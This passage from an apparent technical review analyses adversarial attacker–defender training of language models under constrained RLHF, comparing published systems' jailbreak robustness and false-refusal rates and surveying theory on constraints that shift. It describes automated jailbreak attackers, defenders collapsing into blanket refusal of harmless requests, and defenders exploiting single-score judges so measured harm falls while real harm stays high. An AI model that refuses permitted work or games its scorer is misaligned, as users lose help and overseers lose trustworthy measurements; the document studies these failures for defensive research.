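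Lowering λ does not immediately bring back the answers, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. At an answer rate of 0.1 percent, about one in nine batches of 128 responses contains an answer. The expected push towards answering is also weak. In a choice between two responses, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the answer rate, so for the same difference in score it is about 275 times smaller at 0.1 percent than at 50 percent.

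*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general version of this result. The expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards of the model's responses to it hardly vary, including under PPO. The Adam optimizer does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

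GRPO makes the problem worse because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if all responses in a group have the same reward, the reward part of the gradient is zero and only the drift penalty remains. With four responses per prompt, 88 percent of groups contain both answers and refusals when the answer rate is one half. When the answer rate is 0.1 percent, only 0.4 percent do. Han's runs used eight prompts per step, so a defender that had collapsed to this rate would produce a mixed group only two or three times in the full 80 steps.

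Learned scorers rarely give two differently worded refusals exactly the same score, so the gradient may not vanish completely in practice. But when every response in a group is a refusal, the defender can learn only which refusal scores highest.

This shortage of mixed groups has also occurred in models that had not collapsed. Han sampled four responses to each of 598 candidate harmful prompts, and only 130 prompts produced both harmful and harmless responses. Training used 120 of those. *CHASE* (2026) applied GRPO to attacker–defender training. Its defender mostly refused one set of prompts and mostly complied with another, and it learned to refuse the harder attacks only some of the time. A second stage of supervised training on good refusals made this behaviour reliable. Another model wrote the refusals where the defender had produced none.

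*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tried to teach models to give up on problems they could not solve by rewarding giving up more than a wrong answer. The models had the opposite problem to a collapsed defender, which refuses everything. They gave up so rarely that ordinary sampling would have needed a prohibitive number of attempts to find enough examples. The paper therefore turned failed attempts into artificial examples of giving up and added them to the training batch. By analogy, adding helpful answers to the batch should speed up a defender's recovery from blanket refusal, but neither study tried this.

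The attacker may get stuck as well. If the defender refuses every prompt, all the attacker's attempts earn the same reward, which gives it no signal for how to improve. The game designed by Liu and colleagues avoids this because the attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, so it can easily score against a defender that refuses everything.

### What resists collapse

The drift penalty pulls the defender back towards a model that still answers, even when every response in a group has the same reward. Its strength depends on which model serves as the reference. Dai and colleagues used the original Alpaca model in the first round and the previous round's model in each later round. If a defender collapsed and then became the reference, the penalty would start to preserve its refusals. Dai and colleagues also trained the defender separately on ordinary good answers, which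 avoids this weakness by supplying helpful text that the defender no longer produces itself.

Harmless prompts in the training batch protect more directly against blanket refusal, as long as refusing them lowers the defender's score. Liu and colleagues call it critical that their attacker also rewrites harmless requests, since a defender that met only harmful prompts could refuse them all. They reward the attacker for preserving the original intent of each request, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless prompts balanced. Wen and colleagues used 15,000 prompts of each kind and penalised false refusals to prevent what they call an "over-safety" collapse. Neither study removed only the harmless prompts to test whether the defender would start refusing everything.

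Han's test with inflated scores suggests how strong these protections can be. With both multipliers at 10, the model refused only 5 percent of harmless test prompts in the run for which Han gives a figure, compared with 3 percent under the original scores. But Han applied the harm penalty only to prompts already labelled harmful, and used the second multiplier to penalise refusals of harmless ones. The usual form of constrained RLHF applies the harm penalty to every prompt and has no second multiplier.

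A stronger attacker does not necessarily damage the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size. Adversarial training left its scores essentially unchanged on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, which a model that refused nearly everything would have failed.

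Adding more harmless prompts does not always prevent false refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) varied the proportions of harmful and harmless conversations used to train a defender. Extra harmful conversations made it more robust against human attackers, but false refusals rose sharply and answer quality fell sharply. Extra harmless ones reduced false refusals only slightly. One possible reason is that a defender may be unable to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. In the worked example, this causes the defender to stop answering harmless prompts even though they make up 70 percent of the total.

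The type of harmless prompt may therefore matter more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared general harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset with harmless examples containing cues that trigger refusal, such as the words "inject", "drop" and "execute" in a database question. Models trained with the Alpaca examples still refused many harmless requests, while those trained with the cue-based examples refused far fewer and still became safer. In the worked example, a defender that learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones could answer the harmless 70 percent without causing harm, so no value of λ would make refusing them the better choice.

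## What have attacker–defender training runs shown?

Four published systems train an attacker and a defender together, and in their recommended versions the defenders still answer most harmless prompts. The designers of all four fix the balance between harm and helpfulness in advance, through reward values, preference rules and the mix of prompts, rather than using a learned multiplier to set the weight on harm. The results therefore show how much a stronger attacker increases refusals when no multiplier is used.

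### How each system balances harm and helpfulness

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, the defender gains or loses a fixed amount (u here) depending on whether its response is harmless, and a second fixed amount (v) depending on whether it refused when it should have. The attacker receives the opposite of both.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | u + v |
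| Harmful | safe reply that is not a refusal | u − v |
| Harmful | harmful answer | −u − v |
| Harmless | ordinary answer | u + v |
| Harmless | refusal | u − v |

A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides which row applies. The 26,000 starting prompts are half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender sees the other half unchanged.

We can work out from the table when refusing pays. On a harmful prompt, a refusal scores 2(u + v) more than a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, it scores 2v less than an ordinary answer. If a share p of the prompts that look a certain way are harmful, and the defender can only answer fully or refuse, refusing is better when

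p > v / (u + 2v)

If u equals v, the defender should refuse when more than a third of such prompts are harmful. If u were ten times v, the cut-off would drop to one in twelve. A learned multiplier on harm would in effect change u during training, which would move the cut-off. In Self-RedTeam the cut-off stays fixed, however well the attacker does.

Heavy refusal is still possible with fixed rewards, though. The cut-off is below one half for any positive u, so if the attacker disguised its prompts so well that harmful and harmless ones looked identical, an equal mix would make refusing better than answering. A safe reply that is not a refusal would score the same as a refusal at that mix. The defender keeps answering because it can tell the prompts apart.

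Wen and colleagues' system, MAGIC, uses the same two rewards with separate models for attacker and defender. It takes the harmful or harmless label from the original request, whereas Self-RedTeam classifies the rewritten prompt. It also applies a stricter standard by counting responses as harmful if its classifier marks them "controversial".

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which uses a judge model's comparison of two responses to the same prompt instead of a numerical harm reward. The judge picks the response that complies more fully if the original request was harmless, and the better deflection (a reply that offers safe information on a related subject) if it was harmful. When the attacker's rewrite has changed the meaning of the request, the judge picks at random, so the defender learns nothing from prompts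 whose harmful or harmless label no longer fits.

This design could not use a multiplier, because comparisons give no absolute level of harm and so no mean cost J to compare with a threshold b. Paulus and colleagues also tried a judge that scores one response at a time, as a cost model does. With that judge, harmful replies to a set of disguised attacks rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent, although the reward curves during training looked better. The curves are not directly comparable because they came from different judges. Paulus and colleagues take the result as a sign that single scores are easier to exploit. If a defender exploited a cost model in the same way, J could fall below the threshold while real harm stayed high.

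The fourth system, AdvGRPO, comes from *Learning to Attack and Defend*. GPT-4.1 scores from 0 to 1 how far each response fulfils a harmful request, and the defender's reward is 1 minus that score. On harmless requests, the reward is a helpfulness score. Training normalises each reward within its group of responses, multiplies it by a weight chosen in advance, and normalises again across the batch.

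AdvGRPO applies its weights after dividing by the standard deviation, the step that cancelled Han's multiplier, so a learned multiplier used as a weight there should still affect the update. But each group contains responses to a single request, which is either harmful or harmless. Raising the weight on harm would therefore make harmful requests count for more in the update, but it would never make refusing a harmless request score higher than answering it.

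In the other three systems, too, refusing a harmless request lowers the defender's reward or loses the comparison, because the training data labels which requests are harmless. Constrained RLHF in its usual form has no such labels, so it lacks this protection against refusing harmless questions when λ is high.

### How often the trained defenders refuse harmless prompts

All four papers report training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all use the same two tests of false refusal. The first is a set of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, phrased to look like attacks. The second, XSTest, has 250 plainly worded harmless questions that sound unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives each paper's own measurements, as percentages before and after training.

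| System | Harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks | Compliance with harmless look-alikes | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 → 31.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

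Every system made the model safer but also made it refuse more of the harmless prompts that look like attacks. Scores on XSTest hardly changed, and with 250 questions, a difference of one or two points is within sampling error.

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the research groups used different judges and settings. The untrained model, for example, scores 82.4 percent on XSTest in one paper and about 95 percent in the others. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports higher XSTest compliance for AdvGRPO (95.6 percent) than for AdvGame (81.2 percent), but it took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, whose untrained model scored 13 points lower. With a 7B attacker, each system's score changed by about a point or less from that of its own untrained model.

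The last two rows are the most useful for judging the effect of a stronger attacker, because the defender and method stay the same while the attacker doubles in size from 7 to 14 billion parameters. False refusals on the look-alikes were 0.8 percent before training, 4.4 percent with the smaller attacker and 11.2 percent with the larger one. This is the clearest sign in the four papers that a stronger attacker can raise false refusals even without a multiplier. However, there is only one reported figure for each attacker, with no spread across repeated runs.

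In the run with the 14B attacker, the defender's helpfulness score on harmless requests stayed high throughout training, so the training curves did not reveal the problem. AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests, and the harmless ones reach the defender as plain text. The defender can therefore learn to associate elaborate phrasing with harm, and a helpfulness score measured on plain requests would not show the mistake. The attackers in the other three systems rewrite harmless requests too, which should discourage this shortcut. However, when AdvGRPO used its 7B attacker, all four systems ended within four points of each other on the look-alikes, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

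Results also vary when another group repeats the training. Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the public Self-RedTeam code and measured 72.8 percent compliance on the look-alikes. Liu and colleagues report 93.6 percent for their own version of the same model.

### Does an adapting attacker cause more false refusals than a fixed one?

Liu and colleagues compared two defenders based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on a fixed set of prompts and the other against an attacker that kept learning. They also tried adding supervised training on ordinary good answers that the model had written before training began. All figures are percentages.

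| Version | Harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks | Compliance with harmless look-alikes | Compliance on XSTest | Win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Adapting attacker | 27.2 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Adapting attacker, plus ordinary answers | 37.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

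Training against the adapting attacker raised false refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 0.8 to 4.5 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for training on fixed prompts. It also reduced harmful replies about twice as much as training on fixed prompts did. Compliance on XSTest did not fall in either case.

The last column measures answer quality, which refusal rates don't capture. Quality dropped sharply whether or not the attacker adapted, since u and v reward the defender for answering harmless prompts but not for answering them well. Adding ordinary answers restored quality but reduced safety somewhat. A constrained RLHF run that tracked only refusals would miss this kind of drop in quality.

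Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect on refusals. When they froze their trained attacker and let only the defender learn, compliance was 91.6 percent on the look-alikes and 81.2 percent on XSTest. When the attacker kept learning, the rates were 96.8 and 94.5 percent.

"Fixed" means something different in each comparison. Liu and colleagues' fixed prompts were plain requests that no attacker had rewritten, while Wen and colleagues' frozen attacker kept producing skilled rewrites in the same style. A defender can overfit to one style and refuse everything that resembles it. When Wen and colleagues replaced the attacker with an untrained model, the defender's compliance with the look-alikes fell further, to 87.6 percent.

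In both studies, most versions that resisted attacks better also refused more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Of the versions Wen and colleagues trained, their full system had the highest compliance but also the most harmful replies, at 19.8 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for the version with a frozen attacker and 8.0 percent for the one with an untrained attacker. So the extra refusals may depend less on whether the attacker adapts than on how far training reduces harmful replies. That would matter when choosing the threshold in constrained RLHF, because a lower threshold requires training to reduce harmful replies further.

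The one large exception is the drop to 49.6 percent described earlier, when Wen and colleagues trained a defender only on plain harmful requests. Liu and colleagues trained a defender from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on equal numbers of plain harmful and plain harmless requests, and it complied with 98.5 percent of harmless requests. The studies used different algorithms and classifiers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless prompts. But the gap is far larger than any these papers measured between a fixed and an adapting attacker.

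### Heavy refusal without a multiplier

Some training runs ended in heavy refusal. Self-RedTeam normally lets each player reason privately before it writes its prompt or response. When Liu and colleagues removed this hidden reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 98.4 percent before training to 52.8 percent after it. The recommended version, which has both hidden reasoning and supervised training on ordinary answers, reached 93.6 percent. With hidden reasoning alone, compliance was 85.2 percent, so the reasoning accounts for about 32 of the 41 points between the recommended version and the one without reasoning, and the ordinary answers account for the rest.

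Even at 52.8 percent, the model was still generally helpful. It complied with 98.5 percent of XSTest prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions was 23.3 percent, down from 24.7 percent at the start. It refused prompts because they looked like attacks, and it gave harmful replies to only 2.4 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks. These results fit the break-even calculation, in which a defender that cannot tell harmful disguised prompts from harmless ones does best to refuse them all. Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

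Hidden reasoning did not help every model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's compliance was slightly higher without it (95.2 percent) than with it (94.0 percent). When Wen and colleagues added hidden reasoning to their defender, also a Qwen2.5-7B model, its XSTest compliance dropped to 70.0 percent, and they left hidden reasoning out of the final system.

Liu and colleagues found a more extreme collapse in compliance when they compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training. That method trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, so it needs no attacker that writes prompts. It reduced XSTest compliance from 92.4 to 0.4 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8 to 55.2 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. Self-RedTeam scored 94.8 and 96.4 percent in the same comparison.

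Neither collapse involved a learned multiplier, so rising refusals in constrained RLHF do not by themselves show that λ is the cause. The latent training result may also overstate that method's usual tendency to collapse. Liu and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own system, and they note that it is sensitive to technical choices such as which layers to target.

The two collapsed Llama models failed on different tests:

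| Llama-3.1-8B after | Compliance with harmless look-alikes | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 82.4% | 0.4% |

Each test alone would have almost completely missed one of the failures. Any safeguard that relies on a measured refusal rate can likewise miss failures that its test prompts don't cover. If developers limit refusals only on plain questions, a defender can stay within the limit and still refuse half the harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

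### How much the attackers changed the prompts

The argument that a multiplier can overreact depends on the attacker changing the harm cost during training. None of the four papers measures this change directly, but they contain some evidence about how the attacker's prompts change.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks per system, taken from near the end of training, by tactic. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 percent of attacks against a fixed defender, but no tactic exceeded 30 percent when the defender learned too. They argue that each improvement in the defender removes the reward for the tactic it blocks, so the attacker shifts to another. If so, the prompts keep changing for as long as both models learn, and each new tactic that works would push J up again.

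The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead settled on a narrow range of approaches, and two techniques meant to keep their output varied did not fix this. With such an attacker, J might rise once and then decline as the defender learned the pattern. That is the easier case for a multiplier, but the defender would get little practice against other attacks. AdvGRPO's defender remained weaker on an older collection of human-written attacks, and the paper suggests the narrow training attacks as a possible reason.

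Training also starts far from balance in AdvGRPO. The attacker trains alone first, so its success rate is already high when the defender starts training. The defender then becomes safer, and both rewards fluctuate until they settle after about 500 steps. If the same harm scores had been used to update a multiplier λ, the early violation would have been large, and λ would have started rising before the defender could adapt. Starting both models untrained avoids this, but the defender then wins quickly and the attacker has few successes to learn from.

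An attacker's prompts can become easier during training as well as harder. In Self-RedTeam, one Llama model played both attacker and defender, so the safety training sometimes made the attacker refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues saw this in fewer than 10 percent of checkpoints. In constrained RLHF, such refusals would lower J without any improvement in the defender, and λ would fall just before attacks resumed in another run or in actual use.

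### A learned multiplier on the attacker

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, do use a learned multiplier in adversarial training, but they apply it to the attacker. RedRFT is a software library for training one language model to find prompts that draw toxic responses from another. Left alone, such an attacker can drift into text that no person would write. The library therefore gives each prompt a gibberish score and solves a constrained problem:

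maximise the toxicity of the target's responses plus a bonus for new prompts, subject to mean gibberish ≤ a set limit

The multiplier works as it does in constrained RLHF, except that the constraint limits gibberish instead of harm. Among the five methods Zheng and colleagues implemented, one that treats attack training as a constrained optimization problem did better than a similar one that only adds a bonus for variety. So a learned multiplier can help train an attacker.

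The result does not carry over to a defender's multiplier, because the gibberish score depends only on what the attacker writes. The target model does not train, and the attacker's starting texts come from fixed datasets of film reviews and instructions. If mean gibberish rises above the limit, the attacker has changed, and a higher penalty is the right response. A defender's harm cost also depends on prompts that someone else chooses, so it can rise even when the defender has not changed.

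### The missing experiment

The four co-training systems have an adapting attacker but no learned multiplier on the defender, while RedRFT has a learned multiplier but keeps the defender fixed. None of these studies can therefore show whether λ rises in response to new attacks, or what happens to refusals if it does.

An experiment could start from a system with separate attacker and defender models, such as MAGIC. The researchers would replace its fixed harm reward with a cost model, a threshold and a learned λ. They would also need to apply the cost to every response, as constrained RLHF does, and drop the separate penalty for refusing harmless requests. Otherwise the labels on the training data would protect the harmless prompts and hide the effect. Three versions of the run would separate the possible causes:

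| Attacker | Multiplier | What the run isolates |
|---|---|---|
| frozen | learned | the multiplier's behaviour when the attacker stops improving |
| keeps learning | learned | the full combination |
| keeps learning | fixed at the average λ from the full combination | the attacker's own effect on refusals |

Each run would record J, the violation g and λ at every step. The researchers would also regularly test the current defender on prompts saved from earlier in training, to separate the defender's effect on J from the attacker's. They would track false refusals on both ordinary questions and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, since the defender can get much worse on one kind without getting worse on the other.

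If the cost-shift account is right, λ should rise in the full combination while the harm cost on the saved prompts stays level or falls, and false refusals should climb well above those in the run with a fixed λ. The account would be wrong, or at least unimportant in practice, if λ rose only when the defender also did worse on the saved prompts. It would also fail if false refusals rose equally in both runs with a learning attacker, because the attacker alone would then explain the increase.

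The runs would need repeating because results vary between them. Over three repetitions of the full AdvGRPO method, the rate of harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 16.9 points when the attacker had no training beforehand. If the false refusal rate also has a standard deviation of about 5 points, three repetitions of each version would not be enough to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 9 points, though they would be enough to detect a collapse into blanket refusal. The runs need modest computing power by the field's standards. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs in roughly two to four hours per run.

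## Can any multiplier rule keep up with a constraint that moves?

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest we have to a general answer is mathematical work on learning when rewards and constraints change over time. A multiplier rule can keep up on average if the total change is limited, but no rule can always match the best policy chosen in hindsight if an opponent can change the constraint freely. These theorems cover small or simply structured problems, so applying them to language models is an inference.

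### Regret, violation and the variation budget

We can divide training into T rounds. In round t, the defender uses policy πₜ, with mean reward Rₜ(πₜ) and mean cost Jₜ(πₜ). R and J have the subscript t because both functions can change between rounds even if the policy stays the same.

Regret is the total reward lost by not using the best allowed policy:

regret = Σₜ [Rₜ(πₜ*) − Rₜ(πₜ)]

where πₜ* earns the most reward of all policies that meet the threshold in round t. Cumulative violation is the total excess of mean cost over the threshold, or zero if that total is negative:

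cumulative violation = max(0, Σₜ [Jₜ(πₜ) − b])

The variation budget B is an upper limit on how much the problem changes over the whole run:

Σₜ (‖rₜ − rₜ₋₁‖ + ‖cₜ − cₜ₋₁‖ + ‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖) ≤ B

Here r and c are the reward and cost functions, P gives the probabilities of what the learner sees next, and ‖·‖ is the size of a difference. If the reward and cost models stay fixed and each conversation is a single exchange, P is the distribution of prompts, and only P changes. An attacker that moves 0.1 of the total probability from one kind of prompt to another uses 0.2 of the budget, because one probability falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1.

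A guarantee is useful if regret and violation grow more slowly than T, because the average per round then shrinks towards zero.

### When the total change is limited

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) proved the first guarantee of this kind for changing constraints. A CMDP, or constrained Markov decision process, is the standard model of a learner that moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and must keep some average within a limit. "Primal-dual" means the method alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, as constrained RLHF does. The paper's constraint requires a safety score to stay above a limit, which is equivalent to keeping a harm score below a limit.

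Each round of their algorithm has three parts:

1. The policy shifts towards actions with a high estimated value of reward plus λ times safety. At regular intervals it first resets to choosing every action with equal probability.
2. The multiplier changes by a multiple of the estimated violation, much as in the additive rule. It carries over when the policy resets.
3. The algorithm re-estimates reward and safety from recent rounds only, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

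The resets and the short memory deal with change by discarding old data, which describe a problem that no longer exists. The policy has to reset more often when there is more change, which B measures. In one version with few states, a run of 10,000 rounds needs a reset about every 464 rounds when B is 1 and about every 22 rounds when B is 100.

The proof needs one of two assumptions about the constraint. The first is uniform strict feasibility, which means that some policy beats the threshold by at least a known margin γ in every round. This puts an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, so a standard update is enough. The second is that the amount the constraint changes within each stretch between resets is known. Some policy must still meet the threshold in every round, but it doesn't have to beat it by any margin. The optimal multiplier may then have no upper bound, so the update includes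 a term that pulls the multiplier λ towards zero. The safety estimates also get an extra bonus that matches the known amount of change, because a large λ would otherwise magnify their errors.

With few states and strict feasibility, regret and violation are both at most of order T^(2/3) × B^(1/3) / γ. With known local change instead, the bounds can be of order T^(2/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for violation, or of order T^(3/4) for both. In both settings, B also has to cover how much the best policy changes between rounds, and the algorithm has to know B in advance.

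With γ and all the other constants set to 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 464 when B = 1, or about 0.05 per round. When B = 100, it is 2,154, or about 0.22 per round. If the problem changes by 1 in every round, B is 10,000 and so is the bound. Total regret can't exceed 10,000 anyway when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative in that case.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, removed the need to know B by adding an outer learning algorithm that tries different settings of the inner one and restarts it. This change increases regret. They also reduced cumulative violation to zero by aiming for a slightly stricter threshold than the real one, as long as the run is long enough and every round is strictly feasible.

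The theorem for a known budget applies only to extremely long runs. Its formula requires more than 10³⁶ rounds even for a trivial problem with one state, one action and the largest possible margin. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so shorter runs may well work in practice.

The more recent *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) lets an adversary choose the losses, which serve as the reward, with no limit on how much they change. The constraint costs are random but always come from the same distribution. That would suit a defender whose users keep changing their minds about what is helpful while the harm on a given set of prompts stays the same, but in attacker–defender training the harm cost changes.

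| Guarantee | What may change | Must B be known? | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, strict feasibility | rewards, costs and transitions | yes | T^(2/3) B^(1/3) | T^(2/3) B^(1/3) |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | rewards, costs and transitions | yes | T^(4/5) B^(1/3) | zero for very large T |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | rewards, costs and transitions | no | T^(8/9) B^(1/3) | zero for very large T |
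| Yu and colleagues | losses only | no budget needed | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |

(The first three rows are for problems with few states. Yu and colleagues allow many states but assume a linear structure, and they measure regret against the best single policy for the whole run.)

### A game that no learner can win

If the constraint can change without limit, no learner can in general meet it and also match the best fixed policy in hindsight that meets it on average over the whole run. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*. Their counterexample is a game with two options on each side and a threshold of zero. The labels in the table are an interpretation for the case of a defender, since the original game has only numbered rows and columns.

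| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Refuse | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The learner has to choose before it knows which kind of round it faces. If half of all rounds are hard, the benchmark is answering every time, which has an average cost of zero and an average reward of 1.

The opponent plays hard rounds until the learner's share of answers has fallen to three quarters. It then plays an equal number of easy rounds and starts again. Suppose the first stretch lasts 100 hard rounds, in which the learner answers 75 times and refuses 25 times. Its total reward and total cost are both 50. It answers all of the next 100 easy rounds, for a reward of 100 and a cost of −100. Over the 200 rounds, it averages a reward of 0.75 and a cost of −0.25. In hindsight the 25 refusals were unnecessary, and always answering would have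 earned an average reward of 1.

The learner could not have known that. If it had gone on answering, the opponent would never have switched to easy rounds, and the average cost would have stayed at 1. So the learner must either break the constraint or refuse so often that it earns less than the benchmark. Mannor and colleagues show that a learner that meets the constraint has an average reward of at most 7/8 at the end of each easy stretch, when the benchmark is 1. This gap of at least 1/8 does not shrink over time, so regret grows in proportion to T. The proof covers every learner, whatever rule it uses for λ.

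This does not contradict Ding and Lavaei, whose benchmark policy is easier to beat because it must meet the threshold in every round separately. In a hard round, that policy can answer only half the time and earns 0 on average. In an easy round, it always answers and earns 1. It averages 0.5 over the 200 rounds, compared with the learner's 0.75.

Later research responded to the impossibility result by turning to benchmarks that satisfy the constraint in every round, according to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025). A fixed policy of this kind would earn only 0.25 in the 200-round example. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed an intermediate benchmark that must meet the constraint over every window of K rounds. In the example, K = 1 gives a benchmark of 0.25 and K = 200 gives 1.

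The stricter requirement on the benchmark seems more sensible for harm, because few developers would want to copy a policy that answers every hard prompt and relies on easy prompts to bring average harm back down. The impossibility result is therefore weaker evidence against multipliers in safety training than it first appears.

### Settling for a fraction of the reward

Another response is to keep the demanding benchmark and accept only part of its reward. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) guarantees the learner a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of that reward over T rounds, minus a term of order √T, with constraint violation also of order √T. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and costs between −1 and 1, and ρ is the margin by which some fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture, meets the constraint in every round. The guaranteed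 fraction is one half when ρ is at its maximum of 1, and one eleventh when ρ is 0.1.

Their algorithm begins with a "play phase", in which one learner adjusts the decisions and another adjusts the multiplier. If total violation gets too large to make up in the remaining rounds, the algorithm enters a "recovery phase" and drops reward from the objective. When ρ is 1 and the run is very long, the switch happens once total violation exceeds roughly half the number of rounds left. For a defender whose safest option is to refuse, the recovery phase would, by design, amount to blanket refusal until the end of the run.

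Castiglioni and colleagues also prove that the recovery phase, a precaution against constraints that move, almost never starts if rewards and constraints both come from fixed distributions. Setting it up requires a lower bound on ρ. The learner can't estimate that bound from early rounds when an adversary chooses the constraints, because ρ may look large at first and shrink later.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, give a guarantee that weakens gradually as the rewards and constraints change more. Their regret and violation are both of order √T + C, where C, the "corruption", is the total distance, summed over rounds, between the actual rewards and costs and the fixed set of values that minimizes this total. They don't let slack in one round cancel a violation in another, since avoiding one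 collision does not undo an earlier crash. When C is unknown, a master algorithm runs several copies of the method with different guesses of C and learns which to follow. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) achieves the same order in the simpler case of repeated choices from a fixed set of options, and its C counts only changes in the constraints.

Corruption and variation measure different things. Suppose a certain response has a harm cost of 0.2 in normal rounds and 0.8 under a stronger attack. Over 1,000 rounds, three patterns of attack give these totals:

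| Pattern | Variation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises halfway through and stays high | 0.6 | 300 |
| Cost rises for 10 rounds and then returns | 1.2 | 6 |
| Cost alternates every round | 599 | 300 |

The top row describes an attacker that finds a better tactic and keeps it. The variation stays small however long the run is, so a bound like Ding and Lavaei's remains informative. But C grows with T, so the √T + C bound no longer guarantees anything useful. A brief successful attack adds little to either measure. If the attacker constantly switches back and forth, neither bound is useful.

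### Refusing satisfies the assumption

Nearly all of these results need strict feasibility, often in every round. This can be hard to satisfy in robotics or power supply, where some situations may have no safe action, but a language model can nearly always refuse. If refusals have a harm score of −3 on every prompt and the threshold is zero, a policy that refuses everything meets the constraint with a margin of 3, however good the attacker is. This is enough to guarantee strict feasibility, even though developers are trying to avoid such a policy.

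A policy that refuses every request can still fail to satisfy the cost constraint. If the cost model reacts to trigger words, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues, a refusal that repeats the words of a harmful request might get a high cost score. Adding a limit on false refusals would also rule out this policy, because refusing everything would exceed that limit.

A bound on violation therefore doesn't rule out blanket refusal, which never violates the constraint. Under the usual definition, refusing even offsets later violations. If a defender refuses everything for the first half of a run at a mean cost of −3, then gives harmful answers for the second half at a mean cost of 3, its cumulative violation is zero. Stradi and colleagues' measure would count the harmful answers as violations, but it wouldn't penalize the refusals.

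Regret does penalise refusals, so a learner with a regret bound can't refuse everything for ever if a better allowed policy exists. How much this helps depends on how good the best allowed policy is. In the earlier example with indistinguishable prompts, tripling the harm of a bad answer cut the permitted answer rate to 17 percent. A defender that answers 0.1 percent of prompts then earns only about 0.12 points less per prompt than the best allowed policy, although a model that answered everything would earn 0.7. Regret doesn't count most of the lost helpfulness, because the best allowed policy also refuses most prompts. Regret is also measured only on training prompts, so refusing harmless questions that never appear in training doesn't affect it.

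Regret and violation are totals over the whole run, which makes sense for a system that serves people while it learns. But responses during safety training usually reach no user, and developers release one version of the model at the end. With a bound of 464 over 10,000 rounds, a defender could do perfectly for 9,536 rounds, then refuse everything for the last 464 and lose a full point of reward in each. The released model would be useless even though the guarantee held.

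### When the attacker reacts

Ding and Lavaei have in mind changes such as weather and traffic, which do not depend on what the learner does. Their algorithm receives the budget before training starts. A trained attacker, however, changes in response to the defender, as the shifting tactics in Liu and colleagues' runs suggest.

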